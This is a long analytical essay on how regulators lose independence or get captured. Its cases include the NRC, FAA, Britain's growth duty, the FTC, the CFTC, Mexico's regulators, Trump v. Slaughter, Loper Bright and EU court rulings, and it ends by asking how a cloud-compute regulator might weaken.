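In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three roles, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*: running the weapons programme, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC tried to write safety rules that would not hold back the new industry, which *History* calls a difficult goal. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and siting were too weak. By 1974, according to *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it.

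In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate energy research agency took over promoting nuclear power (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC's narrower mandate made it a stronger safety regulator than the AEC, because its job did not include helping to sell reactors.

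The FAA kept its roles of both promoting aviation and regulating its safety for another two decades. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner brought it down in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had recommended fire detection in such holds after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. In October 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and told it to treat safety as its highest priority.

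This reform was weaker than the AEC's breakup. The legislators who settled the final text wrote that they meant only to address the public's perception of a conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Nine years after the reform, the FAA created the programme under which Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX, so removing the duty to promote aviation did not prevent close ties between the agency and the industry.

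### Nuclear power since 2024

The argument for giving the NRC back some role in promoting nuclear power is that the agency has delayed new reactors. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation, according to the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14300. The order criticises the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power. But the NRC caused only part of the delay: it took about four years to license the two reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, and the owners then took more than eleven years to build the first.

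A regulator with only a safety duty can make society less safe. Imagine that an extra year of review lowers the expected deaths from a reactor accident by 0.1, while the coal plant that the reactor would replace kills 20 people that year through air pollution. A regulator that counts only reactor deaths has reason to order the review, even though more people die overall. A regulator that counts both would approve the reactor sooner. However, anyone can claim the pollution benefit for almost any reactor, while the accident risk is an estimate that depends partly on the applicant's own analysis. A commission under pressure to approve could use the pollution benefit to excuse weak evidence about the accident risk.

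In 2024 Congress moved cautiously towards the broader approach. The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include commitments to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Utility Dive reported that the Act passed the Senate overwhelmingly, with support from both parties. The industry's trade groups welcomed it. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2024) argued in *“ADVANCE Act” Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* that the Act directed the NRC to protect the industry's finances and to enforce only the bare minimum of safety.

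The NRC's own lawyers read the law more narrowly. In *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the NRC remained an independent regulator with no promotional role. An early draft of the Act would have added improving "the general welfare" to the NRC's mission, but Congress dropped those words and required the new statement to respect the 1974 law. The lawyers therefore thought the NRC had no authority to weigh wider social costs and benefits when deciding whether a reactor was safe. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, instead describes the Act's purpose as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy.

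In January 2025 the NRC changed its mission statement to say that it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* gives the old and new texts). The NRC had previously promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which is still the legal standard.

President Trump went further in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It told the commission to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when licensing reactors, which is close to what the NRC's lawyers had said Congress left out. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the legal test for a licence stayed the same. But the order also changed the conditions in which staff apply that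 test:

- The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on keeping an existing one running within a year. Caps on its hourly fees enforce these deadlines, so a slow review costs it money.
- It must rewrite its regulations within 18 months.
- It must cut staff, although it may add people to license new reactors.
- It must reduce its committee of outside safety experts to the legal minimum.

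The White House budget office can now also review the NRC's safety rules before they take effect (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The 1998 budget threat had changed how the NRC inspected plants, but not the agency's purpose.

The NRC has become faster. It renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under twelve months, a record for that type of review, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). It is less clear whether the NRC can keep this up. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing that the NRC was meeting its targets because applications were arriving almost one at a time, as EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks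 NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* records.

The NRC's staff also shrank by about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither power and had only awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Even so, Freedom Bunker quotes the report as finding that most interviewees were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety.

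Radiation policy gives the best evidence of how much independence the NRC has kept. The order called two of the NRC's radiation principles flawed: the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, and the rule that firms must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the rule. It proposed to keep the model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is completely safe (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The commission therefore rejected the president's view of the science but offered the industry much of the relief he wanted.

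The proposal would change how plants treat doses below the legal limit, which for a worker is normally 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. The existing rule requires a plant to reduce a worker's dose from 2 rem to 1 if it can do so cheaply. The proposal would replace that general duty with precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the existing rule to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and also to go as slowly as is reasonable. Lyman replied that firms would lose an incentive to protect people. The NRC expects doses to stay low anyway, partly because working in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a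 longstanding radiation*.

Other changes reduce outside checks on the NRC and its own checks on plants:

- NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, and those for emergency preparedness by 56%. One of them said these mature programmes rarely found problems. The commissioners had not decided when Nilsen wrote in March 2026.
- A rule finalised in October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. Opponents feared it would bypass civilian oversight, but the NRC said it would still review every design independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
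- A rule published on 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for hearings on contested licences. The NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have made it harder for local groups to take part, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- A rule published on 17 November 2026 ends the expert committee's routine review of licence renewals. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

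None of this proves that American reactors have become less safe, but a lack of accidents would not prove that they are still as safe as before. If each of about 95 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of two years without one would be about 98%. If weaker oversight doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 96%. Nieh has defined success for the agency as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). He can measure that within a year, whereas a rise in accident risk might go undetected for decades.

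### Britain's growth duty

Britain has applied a milder version of the same idea to many regulators at once. A 2015 law, in force since 2017, requires them to "have regard to" the desirability of promoting economic growth. Conservative ministers wanted officials to consider what delay and paperwork cost businesses. In 2024 the government extended the duty to Ofgem, the water regulator Ofwat and the communications regulator Ofcom. The Labour government elected that year also pressed regulators to support growth.

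The duty did not take away any powers. A regulator that must have regard to growth has to consider it, but can decide that another duty matters more. The official guidance also says that the duty does not excuse firms that break the rules. But the duty does give firms another argument against decisions they dislike.

A duty to promote growth also does not always mean lighter regulation. Water shortages have held up new housing around Cambridge, so Ofwat might support growth by letting companies charge more to build reservoirs. But a minister who wanted lower bills before an election could also cite growth, because households would have more to spend on other things. A regulator with such a broad duty can justify either decision, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has given in to pressure.

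The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has had a separate objective since 2023 to support growth and international competitiveness. In January 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, offered the prime minister a list of ways to help, including simpler mortgage rules. He also asked for agreement on how many failures would be tolerable if the FCA took more risk. Such an agreement would make the trade-off explicit, so voters could hold the government responsible for it.

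### The Federal Trade Commission and children's advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer and competition regulator, can act against business practices that are "deceptive" or "unfair". In 1978 its staff proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. They also proposed banning advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to damage their teeth. The proposal depended on the word "unfair", because an advertisement for a sweet cereal that makes no false claim may not be deceptive but can still exploit a four-year-old who takes it for part of the programme.

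Broadcasters, advertisers and makers of toys, cereals and sweets lobbied Congress to stop the FTC. The commission was also pursuing funeral directors, used-car dealers and insurers, who had their own complaints. The Washington Post, whose owner also owned television stations, accused the commission in an editorial of trying to become a "national nanny".

Congress could not agree on the FTC's future, and its temporary funding ran out at the end of April 1980. Agencies had previously kept working through such gaps, but the attorney general had just ruled that they had to stop, so the FTC closed on 1 May. Congress restored its funding almost at once. Later that month, President Jimmy Carter signed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for this rule on advertising to children, or for a similar one.

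The FTC ended the proceeding in 1981, and the ban on such rules remains in force. The 1980 law also let Congress veto the FTC's rules without the president's signature. In 1982 Congress used this power to block a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose defects they knew about, but the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes a year later. The FTC continued to bring cases against individual firms.

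By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is good evidence that the industries wanted this change and worked for it. Whether it harmed the public is more disputed. Supporters of the law argued that a few unelected commissioners should not use a word as vague as "unfair" to decide what the whole country could broadcast. In 1994 Congress answered that objection more directly by defining the term. A practice is now unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The definition limits the commissioners' discretion in every industry, whereas the 1980 ban protected particular advertisers.

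### The derivatives market

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but banks and other large firms also agree them directly with each other. By 1998 these private contracts had a total face value of about $70 trillion, though the amount firms could lose on them was far smaller. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures exchanges, published a list of questions about this private market. Its chair, Brooksley Born, asked whether the CFTC should require firms to keep more records, disclose more or hold more capital.

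The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day. They had a serious legal argument. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, and it was unclear whether some private contracts counted as futures. A bank that owed $50 million on such a contract might ask a court to declare the contract void. The officials feared that the CFTC's questions alone would raise doubts about existing contracts and drive business to London. The banks agreed and lobbied for an exemption.

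In September 1998 fourteen banks put $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with large derivatives positions, to save it from collapse. The fund's near-failure seemed to support Born's concern, but in October Congress barred the CFTC for six months from making new rules for the market. A law passed in December 2000 excluded most private derivatives between large or sophisticated parties from the commission's authority. The CFTC kept its powers over exchanges but could no longer set capital or reporting rules for the fastest-growing part of the market.

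The face value of private derivatives passed $670 trillion by mid-2008. That September, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold far more protection against losses on mortgage securities than it could pay for. A national inquiry called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the financial crisis, although its Republican members dissented from the report. The CFTC might not have prevented AIG's failure, since another federal regulator oversaw AIG's parent company and failed to stop the build-up of risk. But with reporting rules, officials could have seen how much AIG owed and to whom.

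Congress could have resolved the legal doubt by declaring existing contracts valid and still let the CFTC require reports. Instead, it excluded the market from the authority of the agency best placed to notice that the exemption was becoming dangerous. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC authority over most of these contracts.

### Abolition and replacement in Mexico

Mexico wrote the independence of two regulators into its constitution in 2013. The Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) regulated a market in which one company, América Móvil, had about 70% of mobile customers, and the Federal Economic Competition Commission (COFECE) dealt with monopolies in other industries. Courts had often suspended regulators' decisions for years while companies challenged them, so the reform kept most of the new bodies' decisions in force during litigation. Laws passed in 2014 gave two energy regulators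 more control over their money and management, but left them within the executive branch.

Constitutional status let the regulators defend their decisions against politicians. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the IFT, not Congress, had to set the fees that rival companies paid América Móvil for connecting calls. In 2021 the court sided with COFECE and struck down main parts of an energy policy that favoured the state electricity company over private generators.

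President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018, wanted state companies to lead the energy sector. He left vacancies unfilled, and by 2022 COFECE and the IFT each had only four of their seven commissioners. In February 2024 he proposed abolishing both, along with the energy regulators. He argued that they were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and served private companies. Congress passed the reform under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, and it became law in December 2024.

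The reform had a democratic basis, because the governing coalition had campaigned on it and won the 2024 election decisively. In the lower house, the coalition won about 55% of the vote but 73% of the seats, enough to amend the constitution with the Senate's consent. In energy, the evidence points to political control rather than capture by private companies, since the government wanted more freedom to favour firms it owned. The table shows what replaced the four regulators during 2025.

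| Former regulator | Successor | Position in government |
|---|---|---|
| COFECE | National Antimonopoly Commission | Separate public body attached to the economy ministry |
| IFT | Telecommunications Regulatory Commission | Within the government's digital agency |
| The two energy regulators | National Energy Commission and the energy ministry | The commission is within the ministry |

The competition body has kept the most independence. It has its own legal identity and assets, its maximum fines are higher, and its first president, Andrea Marván, had led COFECE. But an ordinary majority in Congress can now change its status. Mexico's president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, without the examination that COFECE candidates had to pass.

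The telecommunications commission also has five members chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It makes its own technical decisions but belongs to an agency whose head serves the president. The government owns telecommunications companies, so the commission is now part of an executive that competes in the market the commission regulates.

The energy commission has the least freedom. It must follow the ministry's plans when it issues permits, and a 2025 law requires the state to supply at least 54% of the electricity on the grid. A private company that wants to build a power plant now needs a permit from a commission inside the ministry responsible for maintaining that share.

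## How do governments and courts take away a regulator's independence?

Mexico's politicians had to amend the constitution to end regulators' independence. In the United States, the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for most federal regulators' independence on 29 June 2026, although Congress had not repealed any law. The regulators kept their duties, powers and budgets, but the president can now dismiss their leaders for any reason.

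### Removal protection before 2026

American laws that protect commissioners from removal usually let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used these words for the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a new president inherits some commissioners from the previous one. No more than three may belong to one party. Removal protection can matter even when no president tries to dismiss anyone, because a commissioner who fears dismissal may avoid decisions the president would dislike.

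In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the president's power over executive officials in broad terms. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power.

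Humphrey was not a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that he was a former Republican congressman whose links with lumber companies the FTC had investigated may have helped him get the job. Removal protection can therefore shield an official close to an industry from a president who wants stricter regulation.

The Court later narrowed the 1935 precedent. In 2020 it let the president dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in 2021 it did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Commissions with several members kept their protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts followed the 1935 precedent in ruling for her. The Supreme Court then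 overruled the precedent by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

### The argument in Trump v. Slaughter

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Its argument has five steps:

1. The constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed.
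2. One person cannot do this alone. Officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, which requires that the president be able to dismiss them at will.
3. The first Congress accepted this in 1789. It deleted a clause that seemed to grant the president the power to dismiss the secretary of foreign affairs, because the clause's opponents thought the constitution already gave him that power. Congress cannot limit a power that the constitution gives the president, such as the power to pardon.
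4. The FTC exercises executive power. It makes binding rules, decides cases against firms and sues them in court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.
5. The 1935 ruling depended on the claim that the FTC exercised no executive power. That claim was wrong, so the ruling cannot justify the commissioners' protection.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, argued that executive power does not include an unlimited power to dismiss officials. Impeachment is the only way of removing officials that the constitution mentions. It lets the president fill senior posts only if Congress has created them and the Senate consents. Before independence, Parliament often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, so the people who ratified the constitution had little reason to think that "executive power" ruled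 out such limits.

Sotomayor also disputed the majority's account of 1789. Congress was then debating whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an official, and no version of the bill said whether Congress could limit the reasons for a dismissal. Roberts replied that the two questions were the same, because Congress cannot control a power that comes from the constitution. But a president could have the power to dismiss officials without the Senate's consent and still need a good reason to use it. Sotomayor pointed out that nearly every scholar who has studied the debate, including some sympathetic to the majority, thinks it left open whether Congress could limit the reasons.

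The two sides also disagreed about later practice. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had created dozens of agencies whose leaders were protected from removal, which Sotomayor took as strong evidence that the arrangement was lawful. Roberts replied that a common practice can still be unconstitutional. He cited the Court's 1983 decision to strike down legislative vetoes, such as the one Congress used against the FTC's used-car rule, although Congress had enacted nearly 300 of them over fifty years. Sotomayor answered that those vetoes broke explicit rules on how Congress makes law, while no explicit rule forbids removal protection.

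The majority has the stronger argument about what the FTC does. The agency enforces the law when it sues companies for billions of dollars, and the dissent did not dispute this. The dissent defended the result of the 1935 ruling with broader reasons than the Court had given at the time. The majority's claim that Congress can never limit the reasons for dismissing the officials who run such an agency is weaker, because the main historical evidence for it concerns a different question.

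### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denied. The majority held in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the president can dismiss a governor only for a substantial cause, and must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond. Trump's social media post gave her neither, so the dismissal was void. Cook stayed in office while the case continued.

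The majority relied on the history of central banking. Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Both influenced the money supply, and the president did not fully control either. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. The Court concluded that early American leaders knew that even a suspicion of political manipulation of money could do harm.

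That harm is a version of the commitment problem, since a government that promises low inflation may cut interest rates before an election to create a brief boom. But the same problem arises when politicians control electricity prices. Sotomayor asked why the Court's reasoning should protect only monetary policy. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, and this work looks much like the FTC's. The Court can distinguish the two bodies by their history, but the practical case for independence applies to both.

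### Which officials Congress can still protect

*Trump v. Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning applies much more widely. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that Congress can no longer protect the senior officials who run executive agencies (their "principal officers") from removal. The table shows the legal position after the two rulings.

| Officials | Protection from dismissal |
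|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | None |
| Heads of other agencies that make and enforce rules, such as the nuclear, energy and product safety commissions | Probably none, by the same reasoning |
| Federal Reserve governors | Dismissal only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
| Judges of specialist courts within the government, such as the Tax Court | Left undecided |
| Lower-ranking officers and civil servants | Existing protections remain, but the Court may reconsider them |
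| Bodies that only investigate and report to Congress | Congress may still protect them |

Some of the affected agencies never had removal protection in their statutes. The law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, does not limit the president's power to dismiss its members, but presidents and courts had long acted as if it did. The ruling therefore took away independence that the commission had only in practice.

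Ordinary staff's protection from dismissal is also uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the opinion were "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already made it easier to dismiss staff in tens of thousands more posts by classifying those posts as policy jobs. If a regulator's inspectors lose their protection too, a president could influence a case without replacing the commissioners.

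Congress can still refuse to confirm a president's nominees, restrict an agency's budget or take away its powers. But Gorsuch warned of a "ratchet effect". Congress can give an agency a new power with simple majorities, which are at most 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. If the president vetoes a later bill to take the power back, overriding the veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Congress can create an independent body to help with its own work, but not one that enforces the law against companies. Outside the exceptions in the table, Congress has to choose between protecting a regulator's leaders and giving the regulator power to enforce its rules.

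### Control without dismissal

Dismissing commissioners is a crude way for a president to direct a regulator, because replacing them takes time and attracts attention. Reviewing the regulator's draft rules gives the president more precise control. Presidents had required such reviews for ordinary executive agencies since 1981, but had generally exempted independent regulators. Trump's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Executive Order 14215, 2025) ended that exemption sixteen months before the Court's ruling.

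An executive order now requires independent regulators to send significant rules to a White House office before publishing them. It also tells the White House budget director to set performance standards for the regulators, according to Lawfare. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not for its regulation of banks.

The order also made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on the executive branch. A regulator with broad statutory powers may be unable to use them if the attorney general reads its statute narrowly, as the Justice Department did with the law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts can still reject the government's interpretation, as three did with the funding law, but only after someone sues.

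In 2025 it was unclear what would happen to a protected commissioner who refused to follow the order. On 13 June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its former chair. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but the White House cited none of these. Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep dismissed members of two employment boards out of office while they sued. A commissioner could therefore expect to lose the job at once, even if a court later ruled the dismissal illegal.

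We cannot tell how Hanson's dismissal affected the commissioners who stayed. In July 2026 they proposed keeping the radiation model that Trump had called flawed, so they did not accept all of his views. But they could no longer count on the law to protect them if he objected.

### Who decides what an unclear statute means

Courts can also take power from a regulator by reading its statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did to the railway commission in 1897. From 1984, the Chevron rule limited this risk by requiring judges to accept a regulator's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, even if they preferred another.

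The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring-fishing companies had challenged a requirement to pay for observers on their boats, because the statute allowed the regulator to require observers but did not clearly specify who should pay. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the regulator's opinion, particularly if it is long-standing, but do not have to follow it.

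The American communications regulator repeatedly changed its mind about whether internet access was a "telecommunications service", which it could regulate strictly, or a more lightly regulated "information service". Appeals courts accepted opposite answers in 2016 and 2019 because the Chevron rule required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In January 2025, another appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, decided for itself that internet access was an information service, and struck down the regulator's rules on how internet providers treat traffic.

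Such rulings matter most for a technology that changes faster than the law. Suppose Congress requires a licence to "train" an AI model with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers then find that a smaller model can be just as capable if it uses more compute each time it answers a question. If the regulator says this also counts as training, a court would now ask whether that is the best reading of the law, whereas it would once have asked only whether the reading was reasonable. If the judges disagreed with the regulator, developers could use the new method without a licence until Congress amended the law.

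Congress can reduce this risk by giving the regulator explicit power to define "train". *Loper Bright* allows such delegations, and judges would then mainly check whether the regulator had stayed within the limits Congress set. But the Court may later restrict such delegations. In his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Gorsuch urged it to enforce stricter limits on Congress's power to let agencies make law, now that the president controls those agencies.

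*Loper Bright* can also protect regulation from politicians. Under the Chevron rule, a new administration could reverse a regulator's interpretation of a law and expect courts to accept the change if it was reasonable. A court's decision on the best reading is harder to reverse. So although the ruling makes it harder for a regulator to extend an old law to a new technology, it also makes it harder for the regulator's future leaders to give up its powers by reinterpreting the law.

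### How EU law restrains governments

European Union (EU) law requires national governments to keep some regulators independent, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against a government that interferes. Three cases show how far this protection goes.

The first case concerned Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, whose six-year term began in 2008. Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and ended his term almost three years early. In April 2014, the Court held in case C-288/12 that this broke EU law. Hungary was free to reorganise data protection, but it had to let Jóri finish his term unless the existing legal grounds for removing him applied. The Court reasoned that a supervisor who could be removed early might obey the government to avoid losing the job.

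In 2013 Spain merged its telecommunications regulator with its competition authority and several other regulators. The merger cut short the terms of the telecommunications regulator's president and one of its board members, who both sued. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held in case C-424/15 that Spain could merge the bodies if the new one was competent, independent and impartial. But Spain could not dismiss the two officials early solely because of the merger unless it had rules to ensure that such dismissals did not threaten the regulator's independence.

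Germany's government restricted its energy regulator without dismissing anyone, by issuing detailed regulations on how to calculate charges for using electricity and gas networks. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-718/18 that EU law gave this task to the regulator alone, so neither the government nor the legislature could tell it which method to use. Germany argued that unelected officials needed such instructions to have democratic legitimacy. The Court replied that democracy allows public bodies outside the government's chain of command if they act within the law and answer to the courts. Parliament can keep some influence, for example over appointments.

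These rulings protect a regulator's independence more broadly than American limits on removal did, because they cover reorganisations and instructions as well as dismissals. The Court of Justice can enforce them against a national parliament because EU law takes priority over national law. But the protection is slow. The Hungarian ruling came more than two years after Jóri lost his post, with less than six months of his original term left. The protection also covers only the fields in which EU law requires an independent regulator, and the EU can change those laws.

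### Accountability and insulation

The courts in the German case and *Trump v. Slaughter* reached opposite conclusions about whether democracy requires elected politicians to control regulators. The American majority argued that voters need to know whom to blame for a bad decision "and whom to fire". If an independent commission makes an unpopular rule, the president can truthfully say that the commission decided, and voters cannot remove its members.

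Expertise alone also cannot settle many of a regulator's decisions. Engineers can estimate how much an extra safety system would reduce the risk of a reactor accident, but they have no special authority to decide what electricity customers should pay for it. Agencies that are independent of the president can still face political pressure. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan, not yet a judge, argued that insulating agencies from the president tends to give Congress more influence over them. Senator Domenici, for example, threatened the NRC's budget as chair of one subcommittee, and only voters in New Mexico could remove him.

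Defenders of independent regulators reply that elections are a weak check on any particular decision, because few people will change their vote over an electricity tariff and a second-term president cannot run again. Sotomayor also stressed continuity and impartiality. Firms and households plan around the law, and they cannot do so reliably if a regulator decides cases according to who supports the president.

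The two arguments apply best to different decisions. Elected politicians have a strong claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, or whether cheap power matters more than clean power, because these choices affect everyone and depend on values. They have a much weaker claim to decide whether a named company has broken a rule, since the president may have a personal or party interest in the answer. The Court ended protection for commissioners who both set general policy and decide individual cases, and left only the question of specialist judges for later. It could have let the president direct general policy while still protecting officials who decide individual cases.

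### Whom an industry has to persuade

Carpenter and Moss count a regulator as captured only if the industry played a part, so a president's control over a regulator is not capture in itself. A president may act on a campaign promise, a belief or a personal grudge, and may use the power against the industry. Roosevelt wanted to replace Humphrey at the FTC with someone more sympathetic to his economic reforms. If he had won the 1935 case, he would have gained political control over the FTC, but this would probably have hurt the firms it regulated.

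Presidential control changes how capture can happen. A firm that wants a favour from an independent commission of five has to persuade three members, some of whom a different party may have chosen. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each member, and each decides independently, its chance of winning a majority is about 6%. If a president makes the decision instead, and is as likely to be persuaded as each member, the firm's chance is 20%, more than three times as high. A firm with a strong case has a better chance with the commission. If it has an 80% chance of persuading each person, it would win a majority of the commission about 94% of the time, but would persuade the president only 80% of the time.

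In practice, commissioners influence each other, and a president is much harder to reach. But a firm that wins the president's support can benefit at several agencies at once. Gorsuch described the opposite danger, that a firm out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Fear of this gives even firms that want no favours a reason to please the president.

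Such influence is also harder to detect. Researchers could detect favouritism among patent examiners because they could compare many examiners and decisions. There is only one president at a time, and a president's favour to a company may be impossible to separate from ordinary policy. The next president will have the same power to dismiss regulators and may end the favour, so a firm that wants lasting protection still has to persuade Congress to write it into law.

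## How would a regulator of cloud compute lose authority?

No country has a single independent regulator for cloud compute. Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union deal with the market power of cloud providers, and an office of the US Commerce Department controls who may obtain advanced AI chips. The British and American bodies came under heavy political pressure in 2025 and 2026, so their experience is the closest evidence of how a dedicated regulator might weaken.

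### Is cloud compute a natural monopoly?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of what British customers spend on cloud services, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google has about 10%, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, and American merger guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The three firms alone contribute 3,300 (1,600 + 1,600 + 100) if AWS and Microsoft have 40% each, and 1,900 if they have 30% each.

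Cloud compute is better described as a concentrated market that customers find difficult to leave than as a natural monopoly. A second water network duplicates the first, but a second cloud provider's data centres serve demand that the first provider would have had to build more data centres to meet. Three large firms have also competed for years without the market shrinking to one.

The CMA's inquiry into the cloud market, which ended in July 2025, found that customers very rarely switch provider (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, so customers who leave may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on cloud services and a rival offers the same for 10% less. If moving costs £300,000,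 the company needs three years to recover it. If £30,000 of that is egress fees, abolishing them would shorten this only to 2.7 years. The French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026).

These shares cover cloud services in general. Training a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips working together, and some developers own their data centres, so the market for training compute may look different.

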